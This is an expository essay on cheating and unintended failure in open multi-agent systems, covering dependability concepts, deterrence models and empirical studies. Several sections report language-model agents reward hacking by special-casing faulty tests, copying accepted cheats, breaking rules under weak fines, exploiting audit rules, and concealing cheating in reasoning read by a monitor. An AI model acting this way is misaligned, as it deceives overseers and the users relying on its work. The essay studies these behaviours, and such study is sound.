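# Cheating and unintended deviation in open multi-agent systems: effects on efficiency, joint goals and dependability

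## Open systems of agents and what it means to depend on them

A multi-agent system consists of several agents, programs or machines that each decide what to do and affect one another's results. In many such systems, one organisation builds every agent and can repair or remove any of them. In an open multi-agent system, the agents have different owners and designs, they may join and leave, and no one controls them all. Electronic marketplaces are the usual example. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, a survey of ways to write down the rules of such systems, also include dispute-resolution protocols, virtual organisations and the management of digital media rights.

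Members of an open system do not always follow its rules. A deviation is any departure from the behaviour the rules prescribe, whatever its cause. Cheating is a deviation that an agent chooses because it raises the agent's own utility, a number that ranks outcomes for the agent by benefits minus costs. An unintended deviation is one the agent did not choose for gain, but made because it broke down, made an error, lacked the capacity to comply or misunderstood what to do. A seller who keeps the money and a seller whose server has crashed both leave the buyer without goods. A fine may make the dishonest seller deliver next time, but it will not fix a crashed server. Anyone considering joining such a system therefore needs to know how much harm each kind of deviation does and what still works despite it.

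### Rules and openness

A protocol sets which actions members take or which messages they exchange, and in what order. In an auction, for instance, bids come before the close. A norm is broader and makes an action obligatory, permitted or forbidden. For example, a seller who has taken payment must deliver. Together, protocols and norms determine how an agent is expected to behave.

Moses and Tennenholtz formalised this idea in work that Artikis and Pitt summarise. For each agent i and each state w of the system, Ableᵢ(w) is the set of actions that the agent can physically perform, and Legalᵢ(w) is the set that the system's laws allow it to perform. Three conditions hold: every legal action is physically possible, so Legalᵢ(w) ⊆ Ableᵢ(w); at least one legal action always exists; and each agent knows which actions are legal for it. Good laws then guarantee that, from any state that lawful behaviour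 can reach, an agent with an acceptable goal has a lawful plan that attains it, as long as all the other agents obey.

A deviation breaks that proviso, and different causes affect different parts of the model. A cheating agent knows its legal actions and could perform one, but chooses another action from Ableᵢ(w). An agent whose processor has failed can no longer perform the only action the law allowed it. An agent working from a misread protocol does not know which actions are legal. In all these cases, the guarantee no longer holds for any agent, including those that obey the law. Artikis and Pitt object that the approach assumes compliance and has no mechanism for handling non-compliance.

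Artikis and Pitt think the machinery is necessary because of how they define openness. In an open system, the agents' internal designs are not public, so others can only infer what an agent is up to. The agents need not share any notion of overall utility, and nobody can predict their behaviour and interactions in advance. Many other authors define openness as the freedom to enter and leave, which Artikis and Pitt leave out. A closed trading club of ten rival firms is open by Artikis and Pitt's definition but not by this one, and the reverse is true of identical robots from a single maker that dock and undock at will. The hard cases are open in both senses. Nickles (2007), in *Towards a Logic of Graded Normativity and Norm Adherence*, describes agents of this kind, which are more or less opaque, possibly insincere, and free to come and go, and concludes that no one can guarantee their adherence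 to norms. Free exit adds to the problem because a rule has little effect on an agent that can leave before anyone checks its work.

### Why designers gave up on benevolence

Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) observed in *Deals Among Rational Agents* that virtually everyone then working on multi-agent systems gave their agents identical or non-conflicting goals. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the benevolent agent assumption. Agents in those designs pass on data and do whatever other agents request, so the only remaining problems are how best to help and how to avoid interfering with one another.

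It fails wherever agents work for different people. An automated secretary arranging a meeting has to represent its owner's wishes to another owner's secretary. Even robots building one space station with a shared goal run into small conflicts when fuel runs low or objects drift. A decade later, Rosenschein and Zlotkin (1994), in *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation*, anticipated software agents on home computers that would have to deal with the agents of other people and companies.

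Rosenschein and Genesereth replace the assumption of benevolence with the payoff matrix of game theory. In one of their examples, two agents simultaneously choose move A or B. Each cell of the matrix gives the first agent's utility and then the second's.

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
| First agent plays B | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

The first agent does better by choosing A whatever the second does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the second chooses A, and 2 rather than 0 if the second chooses B. A second agent that works this out will expect A and choose B, which gives it 2 rather than 1. Both agents then get 2, although they would have got 3 and 5 if the first had chosen B and the second A.

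In the model of Rosenschein and Genesereth, binding promises let the agents avoid the outcome that gives them 2 each. Both prefer the outcome that gives them 3 and 5, so both can offer it, and once their offers match, each has to carry out its part. An open system has no one to enforce the promises, so if the second agent keeps its promise and plays A, the first gains 1 by breaking its own. Rosenschein and Genesereth had dropped the assumption that agents share goals but still assumed that agreements could be enforced, and designers of open systems had to work without that assumption too.

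Self-interested agents are not necessarily hostile. They follow a protocol whenever doing so serves their interests, and Rosenschein and Genesereth thought that even enemies might find a mutually useful compromise. A system of benevolent agents can still break down, because any agent can crash. Openness adds another kind of breakdown, since programs by different builders may interpret the same protocol differently.

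### Two senses of "expected"

In the game above, a protocol designed to reach the largest total payoff, 8, prescribes B to the first agent, but an observer who knows the payoffs predicts A. Either move could be called the agent's "expected" move.

Nickles distinguishes adaptive expectations, which predict, from normative expectations, which prescribe. Crespo, Karawani and Veltman (2018), in *Expressing Expectations*, give an everyday example in which one person demands that another be home at 11 p.m., and in that sense expects it, without believing it will happen. They model both attitudes by ranking the situations that might be actual for all one knows; one expects whatever holds in all the top-ranked situations. The expectation is a prediction if the ranking runs from more to less normal, and a demand if it runs from better to worse. In either case someone must hold the expectation, as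 Brons (2026) points out in *On the Semantics and Metaphysics of "Expected"*. A prediction is held by an observer with evidence, and a prescription by whoever backs the rules.

A deviation is a departure from expected behaviour, where "expected" means prescribed rather than predicted. An agent that cheats predictably, like the first agent in the game, therefore still deviates, while a seller who surprises everyone by asking half the usual price does not, provided the seller keeps every rule of the market. How common a behaviour is makes no difference either. If nine sellers in ten overstate the quality of their goods, those nine are still the ones deviating. Nickles's logic relaxes this a little by allowing "soft norms", which weaken to some degree when actual behaviour contradicts them. Soft norms may suit a platform where it is still unclear which rules members will accept, but widespread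 cheating could then weaken the standard that identifies it as cheating.

People easily confuse the two senses. Crespo and colleagues mention drivers who kick a car that "refuses" to start, treating a failed prediction as a broken rule. An operator who punishes an agent for a breakdown may be making a similar mistake.

### From fault to failure

In one example, the members of a computing grid lend one another processing power. In each round, every agent submits one job and the grid assigns it one job to compute. A correct result adds 5 to the submitter's payoff, and computing it subtracts 2 from the worker's. The protocol requires the worker to compute the job and return the result. When all comply, each job yields a surplus of 5 − 2 = 3. The agents have different owners, and a submitter sees only the result, not the computation.

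The standard vocabulary for what can go wrong here comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). In it, service is a system's behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

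Suppose one cell in a worker's memory is defective. The fault is dormant until a job stores a number in the cell. It then becomes active and produces an error, a wrong digit in memory. If the program overwrites the digit before reading it, the error has no effect. Otherwise the error spreads through the calculation until the worker returns a wrong result, which is a failure. For the submitter, the worker's failure is an external fault, which causes an error in the submitter's own data. In the same way, the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. Whether the whole system also fails depends on its structure. For instance, a second copy of the computation might expose the wrong result before anyone uses it.

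A worker that skips the computation and returns an invented number gives the submitter a wrong result, just as a worker with a defective chip does. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults by intent, but what follows from the wrong result is the same in both cases.

Deviation does not always cause failure, since an invented yes-or-no answer may happen to be right. A system can also fail when every agent follows the rules. Avižienis and colleagues measure failure against what the system is for, so a service can satisfy its written specification and still fail its users; the fault then lies in the specification. For example, if the grid's protocol sets no deadline, every worker can obey it and every result can still arrive too late to be useful.

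### Dependability and resilience

A grid that returns one wrong result in a million has failed, but it may still deserve trust. Avižienis and colleagues therefore give two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. The alternative, which provides a test, is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and that decision is sometimes expensive. The first specification for the AAS, a planned American air traffic control system, allowed complete outages of 3 seconds a year, and a new contract in 1994 raised the limit to 5 minutes. Nobody commissions an open system as a whole, and its members may well disagree about which failures are acceptable.

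Dependability covers several attributes:

- Availability is readiness for correct service. In the grid, a submitter finds a worker when it needs one.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service, round after round.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, such as a member's tampering with the list of assignments.
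- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications. Openness strains it, since no one can order the members to install a patch.

Security adds confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure, to availability and integrity. All of these attributes come in degrees, and some conflict with each other. A grid that halts at the first sign of a wrong result may be safer, but it loses availability.

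The taxonomy also defines system A as depending on system B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's own, and it defines trust as accepted dependence. The acceptance may be written into a contract, unthinking, or even unwilling if A has no alternative. Omitted precautions are evidence of trust, so a submitter that makes no provision for wrong results trusts its worker, whatever the worker's estimated reliability. When B is not dependable enough, Avižienis and colleagues list the remedies as improving B, making A less dependent on it, or adding a way to tolerate B's failures. In an open system, someone else owns B, so A cannot debug it, and improving B mostly means giving its owner a reason to improve it.

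*Trustworthy Organic Computing Systems* (Steghöfer, Kiefhaber et al., 2010) divides trust in self-organising systems into several facets. Functional correctness means adhering to the specification when nothing unexpected disturbs the system, and reliability means remaining available under disturbances or partial failure. Credibility is the belief in a partner's "ability and willingness" to take part as desired. Combining ability and willingness is often good enough for a submitter that only has to choose a worker, because an incapable worker and an unwilling one both spoil the job. But it is too coarse for deciding what to do about a worker that has already failed, because it does not distinguish inability from unwillingness.

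A system's past performance is a weaker guide to its future when its parts keep changing. *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* defines resilience as the persistence of dependability in the face of functional, environmental or technological changes. These changes may be foreseen, such as a new software version, or unforeseen, such as a new type of threat, and may take seconds or years. The paper distinguishes resilience from robustness, which is the persistence of dependability with respect to external faults. Such changes interrupt a system with fixed parts, whereas an open system may gain and lose members every day. A grid is dependable if its current members rarely fail those who rely on them, and resilient if that remains true after half of them are replaced by strangers, some careless and some dishonest.

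### Where efficiency, goal attainment and dependability part

Efficiency is a system's total benefit, net of costs, compared with the best attainable. Goal attainment is narrower and means that the agents complete a task that needs several of them, correctly and in time. Neither is a sure sign of dependability. Avižienis and colleagues list performance, dependability and cost as separate properties of a computing system, and the grid illustrates why they are separate.

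Suppose one member of the grid splits a weather forecast into a hundred jobs, each useless without the others. If ninety-nine workers return correct results and one does not, the grid has done nearly as well as it can by a count of correct results, but the member has no forecast. If the grid instead gives each job to several workers and the forecast arrives on time, the duplicated computing has still reduced the surplus. Neither outcome shows whether the member can depend on getting a forecast next month, because dependability concerns how often and how severely the grid fails over a period, and a single success or failure is weak evidence of either.

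Averages also hide how severe individual failures are. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. A grid that earns its surplus of 3 on nearly every job, and once a year passes a wrong load calculation to someone building a bridge, may look excellent in its accounts, but no engineer should depend on it. An overcautious grid almost never lets anyone down, but it accepts so few jobs and checks each at such length that its members miss most of the surplus they could have earned.

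## Cheating for gain

An agent cheats when it breaks a rule of the system for its own gain. In the grid, the rule requires a worker to compute its assigned job. A worker that returns an invented number breaks the rule and saves the 2 it would have spent on computing.

An agent cheats for gain only if the gain is its reason for deviating. A worker that fabricates a result to save the computing cost of 2 would have computed the job if computing had cost nothing. A worker whose power supply fails also saves the 2, but it would have failed to compute the job even then.

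### Hard bargains, loopholes and rules nobody accepted

A seller that opens at three times its lowest acceptable price, and keeps that lowest price secret, gains at the buyer's expense. If the market's rules cover only payment and delivery, the seller has not cheated, because it has broken no rule. The same secrecy would be cheating in a market that required sellers to disclose their costs.

Loopholes are harder to classify. Suppose the grid's protocol says only that a worker must return a number within an hour. A worker that always returns zero obeys the protocol, and the fault lies in the specification. Agents from different builders may not know the rule's purpose, even if it seems obvious, and the guarantee of Moses and Tennenholtz holds only if each agent knows which actions are legal. An unwritten expectation should therefore count as a rule only where members can be presumed to know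 it.

*CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, compared ordinary task prompts with prompts that added "Don't cheat!" or asked for the agent's own work. These reminders could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and the remaining cheating broke a stated rule. The rule was also explicit in the experiments of Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, where language-model agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade special code for the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete, so an agent that wrote such code was cheating.

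An agent can also cheat by breaking a rule it never accepted. If it joins an auction, knows the closing time and bids late in order to win, it has cheated even if its owner never agreed to the closing time. Otherwise any agent could exempt itself by withholding consent. A firm that never joined a trading club does not cheat by breaking the club's rules, because they do not apply to it. A member that nobody told about a rule does not cheat by breaking it either, and its deviation may be a misunderstanding. An agent that breaks an unfair rule for gain still cheats in this sense, even if it has good reasons.

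### Competition and malice

Cheating differs from competition, which may be lawful, and from malice, which may bring the agent no gain. *Adversarial Behavior in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Rehák, Pěchouček and Tožička, classifies actions by their effect on the agent's own utility and on social welfare, the sum of all agents' utilities.

| Type of action | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | Maximises social welfare |
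| Competitive | Maximises its own utility among actions that preserve or increase social welfare |
| Self-interested | Maximises its own utility, whatever happens to social welfare |
| Adversarial | Greatly reduces social welfare for little or no gain to itself |

An action *a* of agent A is adversarial if A had an alternative *b* such that u(*a*) ≪ u(*b*) and u_A(*a*) ≲ u_A(*b*), where u is social welfare and u_A is A's own utility. The idea comes from economic theories of war and crime, in which the aggressor gains less than everyone else loses. An agent with no alternative does not act adversarially, however much harm it does.

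In the grid, fabricating a result raises the worker's payoff by 2 and lowers the submitter's by 5, so social welfare falls by 3. The action is self-interested but not competitive. Whether it is adversarial depends on whether a gain of 2 is small compared with a welfare loss of 3, and the definition sets no threshold. If the result were worth 500 to the submitter, fabricating it would clearly be adversarial. Rehák and colleagues would then call it rationally adversarial, because it is also the worker's best action for itself.

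An adversarial action that is not self-interested is irrationally adversarial in their terms. This comes close to the behavior of a malicious agent, which aims to do harm even at a loss to itself. Such a worker might spend 2 to compute the job correctly and a little more to alter a digit. A fine just large enough to cancel the profit from fabrication would not stop it, since it was already willing to take a loss.

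These definitions do not mention rules, which Rehák and colleagues left for later work, so being adversarial is not the same as cheating. A member that breaks the rules to move its job ahead of another's is cheating, but it may not be adversarial, because it may only transfer a benefit and leave social welfare unchanged. A member can also be adversarial without cheating if it does great harm for a trivial gain in a way no rule forbids.

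Rehák and colleagues also note that rationally adversarial behaviour allows a bargain if agents can transfer utility. A submitter could pay the worker 3 for a correct result. The submitter would keep 2 of its 5 and the worker would net 1, whereas fabrication gives both nothing. The bargain works only if the submitter can tell a correct result from an invented one before it pays.

### Opportunism and hidden knowledge

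An agent can cheat by exploiting what another agent does not know. The economist Oliver Williamson called this opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile". *A Formal Account of Opportunism in Multi-agent Systems* (Luo, 2018) defines it in formal logic, using the example of a seller who knows that a cup has a crack in the bottom and sells it to a buyer who does not know.

The definition of opportunism has three parts. The first is knowledge asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows the sale will benefit the seller and harm the buyer, and knows that the buyer is unaware of this. The second is value opposition, meaning that the sale actually makes things better by the seller's values and worse by the buyer's. The third is the intention to gain. Luo proves that an opportunist in this sense must know of the harm but need not intend it. A free rider, for instance, takes a share of a common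 good without aiming to reduce anyone else's share.

Opportunism is not always cheating. Luo remarks that an agent that hides information cannot be said to have done anything wrong if the system does not forbid it. Selling the cracked cup without mentioning the crack is opportunism in any market, but it is cheating only where the rules require disclosure. Cheating can also be open, as when a member announces that it will submit jobs but compute none.

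Economists distinguish hidden action, where the other party cannot observe what an agent does (such as whether a worker ran the computation), from hidden information, where it cannot observe what the agent already knows (such as the condition of a cup for sale). Hidden action can only be checked during or after the work, but a buyer can inspect a cup before paying.

### The main forms of cheating

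A free rider takes benefits from the others and contributes nothing. A standard experiment, used with language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), gives each of four players 20 tokens per round to keep or put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. If all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 32. If one player keeps its tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, it ends with 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, and each of the others gets 24. If nobody contributes, each has 20. A player always ends the round with more by keeping its tokens, although this lowers the group's total. The game has no rule about contributing, so free riding becomes cheating only where a system prescribes a contribution, as the grid does.

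An agent that fabricates results is harder to notice than one that refuses jobs, because it appears to contribute. The grid worker returns a number in the right format, and Vaid's agents returned programs that passed the faulty test. The victim may rely on such a result for some time before discovering that the agent did no real work.

Agents also make false reports about themselves. A worker might claim a faster processor than it has to attract better-paid jobs. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models this with a principal, the party that relies on the reports. The principal chooses a probability of auditing each possible claim and may have to pay for each audit. An agent certain of an audit has no incentive to misreport, so the principal can save money by concentrating audits on the claims most worth faking. False reports about others are useful to agents that compete for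 the same work. A seller might accuse a reliable rival of never delivering, or vouch for a partner that did not deliver.

Collusion is coordinated deviation by several agents, and it can defeat checks that work against each agent alone. Suppose the grid sends each job to two workers and accepts the result if their answers match. Two workers that invent large numbers independently will almost never match, but if they settle on the same number in advance, they will always match and together save 4.

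### When a sanction deters

The grid can try to make fabrication unprofitable. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *p* the chance of detection and *s* the sanction, a cost imposed on an agent because it was found to have deviated. If the cheat keeps its gain even when caught, its expected advantage over compliance is

(1 − *p*)*g* + *p*(*g* − *s*) = *g* − *ps*.

Cheating is unprofitable when *ps* > *g*, where *s* is the fine the grid can actually collect. A fabricated result saves 2, so if the grid checks a quarter of results and recognises every fabrication among them, the fine must exceed 8. If the checks recognise only four fabrications in five, *p* falls to 0.2 and the fine must exceed 10. If the grid checks only one result in a hundred, the fine must exceed 200 even with perfect recognition. A member earns only 3 a round when everyone complies, so it may well leave rather than pay 200,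 and perhaps return under a new name.

A cheat that is caught may also lose its gain. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) considers an agent that gains *V* if a misleading report passes and loses *L* if an audit exposes it, which happens with probability *p*. If honest and false reports cost the same to prepare, cheating is no longer worthwhile when *p*(*V* + *L*) > *V*. With a gain of 2 and a detection chance of a quarter, *L* must exceed 6. If the costs differ, the right-hand side becomes *V* plus the cost of the honest report minus that of the false one, so the more a false report costs to prepare, the smaller the penalty needed to deter it. The published inequality swaps the two costs, but the version here follows from the paper's utility formulas.

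Both conditions assume that the agent knows the odds and cares only about its average payoff. If so, doubling the chance of detection deters exactly as much as doubling the fine if a caught cheat keeps its gain, and more if the cheat loses that gain. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarises a more general finding from research on human offenders, that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of the sanction.

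### A simulated market for offences

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but in a real system it may depend on how many agents cheat. *An Agent-Based Simulation on the Market for Offenses* (Winoto, 2002) studies this feedback with the aim of governing open multi-agent systems. The simulation follows a model by the economist John Fender. Half of the 2,000 agents are always honest, and the other half choose each period between working and stealing. Wages range from 1,000 to 3,000. A theft pays 2,000 if it succeeds and 500 if the thief is punished, and it costs the victim 2,000. Law-abiding agents also pay for enforcement, which has a fixed budget that can punish about 100 thieves per period.

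With 100 thieves or fewer, punishment is therefore certain, while with 1,000 only one in ten is punished. The tipping point is at 166 thieves, where the punishment rate is about 60%. At that rate, theft yields roughly 1,100 on average. A worker loses about 235 to taxes and theft, so stealing is the better choice for anyone earning less than about 1,330, and about 166 agents earn less than that. If a few more agents steal, the risk for each of them falls and others start stealing too, whereas if a few stop, the risk rises and theft collapses.

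Winoto ran the simulation for 100 periods with new agents steadily replacing old ones. With an initial punishment rate of 60.3%, some runs ended with almost no crime and others with nearly all potential offenders stealing. When 90% of potential offenders guessed the risk instead of knowing the previous period's rate, runs with the same initial rate reached neither extreme. In other runs with agents that misjudged the risk, crime fell close to zero when the initial punishment rate was 100%, rose to almost 100% when it was 40%, and moved between 11% and 26% when it was 65%.

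A grid with limited capacity for checks might therefore do best to check heavily at the start, before cheating becomes common. However, Winoto's agents are built to compare expected payoffs, so the simulation shows what follows if deterrence theory holds and is no evidence that real agents behave as the theory predicts. In *A Study of Malicious Agents in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Winoto and Tang (2008) later used the same economics to argue for intervention in such systems. They accepted that people would sometimes have to intervene but expected automatic mechanisms, such as reputation, to prevail eventually.

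### Audits and fines for language-model agents

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether agents built on language models respond to the threat of a fine. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant, with a prompt that told them to keep costs down and stated an environmental regulation. In its strictest wording, the regulation required certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a violation saved $2,400. One version of the prompt mentioned no fine. The other three described an "unlikely" audit with a fine of $2,400, a "possible" audit with $4,800, or a "likely" audit with $7,200. The expected fine was below the saving when the audit was "unlikely", about equal to it when "possible" and well above it when "likely".

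Under the strictest wording, with no fine mentioned, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the small, unlikely fine was added, five of those ten stayed at 100%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell to 34% and Gemma 4 31B to 48%. Gemini returned to 100% when the audit was likely and the fine large. Deterrence theory explains the recovery, but not why a small fine led to less compliance than no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they took it for a price. Models may also behave as if the penalty is serious when no fine is mentioned, so that stating a small one lowers the penalty they expect.

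The experiment varied the audit risk and the fine together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. With only 25 trials per condition, the uncertainty interval for each percentage is also roughly 20 points wide. The savings and fines went to the company, not the model. This may matter little for an open system, because an owner who profits from violations has reason to deploy an agent that commits them.

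Other results are less favourable to deterrence. In the shared-pot game, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* reports that the option to punish one another raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32. In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected an honesty test cheated no less. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), a simulation in which agents could switch strategies, defectors took over by the second iteration when the prompts gave no explicit punishment costs. A designer cannot assume that agents will infer the threat of punishment, and Gemini's fall to 34% is a reason not to announce a weak threat.

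### Weak points, concealment and imitation

An agent that cheats for gain can choose which jobs to cheat on, whereas a defective chip fails as often on checked jobs as on unchecked ones. If the grid checked results only by day, an agent that fabricates results would compute honestly during the day and fabricate at night.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measures the effect for an agent that reports how strongly each of several factors influenced a decision, while an auditor checks some of the reports. When the chance of an audit rose in proportion to the reported influence, a simulated agent that calculated its best response reported 36.9% of the causal factors as having no influence. When the chance did not depend on the report, every report was truthful. Making 10% of the auditing independent of the report restored truthfulness to about 98%. Actual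 language models adapted much less unless the prompt included a table of rewards, so the simulated figures describe a more calculating agent than those models were.

Cheats can also exploit tolerance for honest mistakes. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies merchants that lose reputation only when their complaint rate exceeds a threshold. Suppose 5% of honest sales and 55% of fraudulent ones draw complaints, and the threshold is 7.5%. A merchant can then lie in 5% of sales without penalty, because its complaint rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 55% = 7.5%. An agent that calculated accurately would have stayed below such a threshold, but a language model instructed to exploit one misjudged it, fabricated in 47% to 77% of cases and lost its reputation.

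Unlike faulty agents, cheating agents have a reason to hide what they are doing, but they do not always do so. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the models tested by Okamoto and colleagues mentioned the regulation in their stated reasoning before recommending an uncertified supplier. The experiment did not penalise them for mentioning it. Vaid describes earlier work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. After the monitor's verdicts became part of the training reward, models under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it.

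Agents also copy cheating that succeeds. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated on the faulty test. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, against 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated. Agents seem to have learned from the record both how to cheat and that cheating was permitted. Permission clearly mattered, since 96% of agents copied a cheat when the record showed it as accepted, but only 68% did so when the record also noted that auditors had later overturned the decision.

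Vaid also placed single cheats in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Agents did not always imitate cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and every agent in the networks followed the rule on a second problem. The networked agents also had the same instructions and mostly used the same model, unlike members of an open system. But where members can see one another's work and the capacity for checks is limited, as in Winoto's simulation, each imitator also lowers the next one's risk of being caught.

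## Deviation without intent

In the grid, a worker with a defective chip may spend the full 2 on computing a job and still return a wrong result. Hardware is only one source of such unintended deviations.

### Mistakes, bad decisions and incompetence

Avižienis and colleagues use the term natural faults for those that involve no human action, typically caused by wear or radiation. They class human-made faults as malicious if someone introduces them to do harm, and as nonmalicious otherwise. Nonmalicious faults come from mistakes or bad decisions. A mistake is an unintended action that the person is not aware of, such as typing a wrong setting that makes a worker round every result to two decimals. A bad decision is an intended action that turns out to be wrong. For example, an operator might switch off a memory check to finish a submitter's urgent job on time, without realising that the result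 could suffer. People often recognise such a decision as a fault only after something has failed.

Cheating can be nonmalicious, so the distinction between malicious and nonmalicious faults does not separate cheating from unintended deviation. An owner who skips a required computation to save 2 wants money and means no harm, so in the taxonomy this is a deliberate, nonmalicious fault, like the operator's. Avižienis and colleagues trace many deliberate faults to trade-offs, some of them economic. A bad decision is therefore an unintended deviation only if the person was not knowingly breaking a rule for gain. If the operator knows that the grid requires the memory check and switches it off to take on more paid jobs, that is cheating, even if the operator expects every result to be correct.

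Avižienis and colleagues also separate accidents from incompetence, because some very harmful mistakes and decisions come from people who lack the skill for the work they took on. Organisations can be incompetent too, as in their example of the AAS, the American air traffic control system, whose failed development wasted $1.5 billion. When the damage is serious, a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether incompetence was the cause. An open system usually has no such body, and its members cannot tell from one wrong result whether a stranger was unlucky or unqualified.

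### Misread rules and mismatched specifications

Two causes of unintended deviation are more common in open systems than in systems where one organisation builds every agent. The first is that builders interpret the same rule or message differently. Suppose the grid requires a result "within an hour", and one builder counts from when the job is assigned while another counts from when its data arrives. If the protocol defines when the hour starts, one builder has misread it, and that builder's agent will sometimes deliver late. Otherwise, neither agent deviates, and the specification is at fault.

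Language-model agents have similar trouble with messages. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes a scheme that sorts failed handoffs between agents into missing data, drifting references, corrupted signals and gaps in capability. A correct answer can also fail because the recipient cannot read its format. *MASLab* (2025) examined a system in which a model had to propose a specified number of agents in a fixed format. Format errors accounted for 53% of incorrect outputs on one set of general questions and 57% on mathematics problems. This case was an outlier, run with a fairly small model.

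The other cause is an agent that works as its owner specified but not as the system requires. An owner may have built a worker for computer graphics, where three correct digits are enough, and then entered it in a grid that requires ten. Tests against the owner's specification will not reveal the problem.

The case is harder when the agent learns. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) notes that designers commonly assume an agent improves the system's performance when it improves its own. A poorly designed measure of the agent's performance can make this assumption false without anyone intending it. For example, if an owner scores a worker by jobs per hour, the worker may learn to stop its calculations early. This is cheating, as with Vaid's agents, if the worker's instructions include the grid's precision rule, and unintended deviation if they don't.

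### How teams of language-model agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied why teams of language-model agents fail. Six experts read about 150 records of runs from five systems and named the failures as they found them. Three annotators then labelled sample runs independently and refined the definitions until they largely agreed. This produced a list of 14 kinds of failure, which OpenAI's o1 model used to label 1,642 runs of seven systems on tasks including programming, mathematics and general assistance. The model found 77% of the failures that human experts had marked, and the experts agreed with 83% of those it reported.

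| Category | Share of recorded failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task specification (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Task verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

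The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of recorded failures, not of all runs. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that an earlier edition based on just over 200 runs gave 42%, 37% and 21% for the same three categories.

These agents had no separate owners with competing interests, so most of the failures were probably unintended, although the labels don't record why they happened. "Information withholding", which made up 0.85% of failures, sounds deliberate. In the published example, an agent in charge of a phone service did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed, and the supervisor did not ask. The logins kept failing, and the agents failed the task.

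The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks, but they ran on different tests and mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. The experiments on design may be a better guide. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, clearer roles raised the success rate by 9.4% with the same model and user request, and a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Cemri and colleagues therefore doubt that better models alone will remove these failures. In an open system, nobody can rewrite the other members' roles, but the protocol can still require checks.

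Such counts cannot show how harmful each failure is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, studied only runs that ended in a wrong answer, and the same misunderstandings may also be common in successful runs. It also allows several labels for one failure, because causes often interact.

### What the partners see

Avižienis and colleagues also classify failures by how they appear to users, and four kinds matter most in the grid:

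- *Silence.* The worker returns nothing. Until the deadline, the submitter cannot tell a crashed worker from a slow one.
- *Wrong timing.* A correct result arrives too late to use or, in some systems, too early.
- *Wrong content.* A result arrives on time but is incorrect.
- *Different answers to different partners.* Two submitters ask the same worker for the same value and receive different numbers, perhaps because the worker restarted from old data in between. Avižienis and colleagues note that such inconsistent failures are usually called Byzantine.

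The same cause can produce several of these forms of deviation. An overloaded worker may finish one job late, drop the next and cut a third short.

A worker that detects and reports its own error lets the submitter turn to someone else. Designers can also build a worker to stop whenever its self-check fails, so that it returns nothing instead of a wrong result, though an oversensitive check will also stop good work. Language models often fail without warning. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases from real patients. On the cases they failed, no system reported uncertainty, requested better images or declined to answer. Some also gave different answers to the same case on different dates.

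### Why redundancy helps where fines do not

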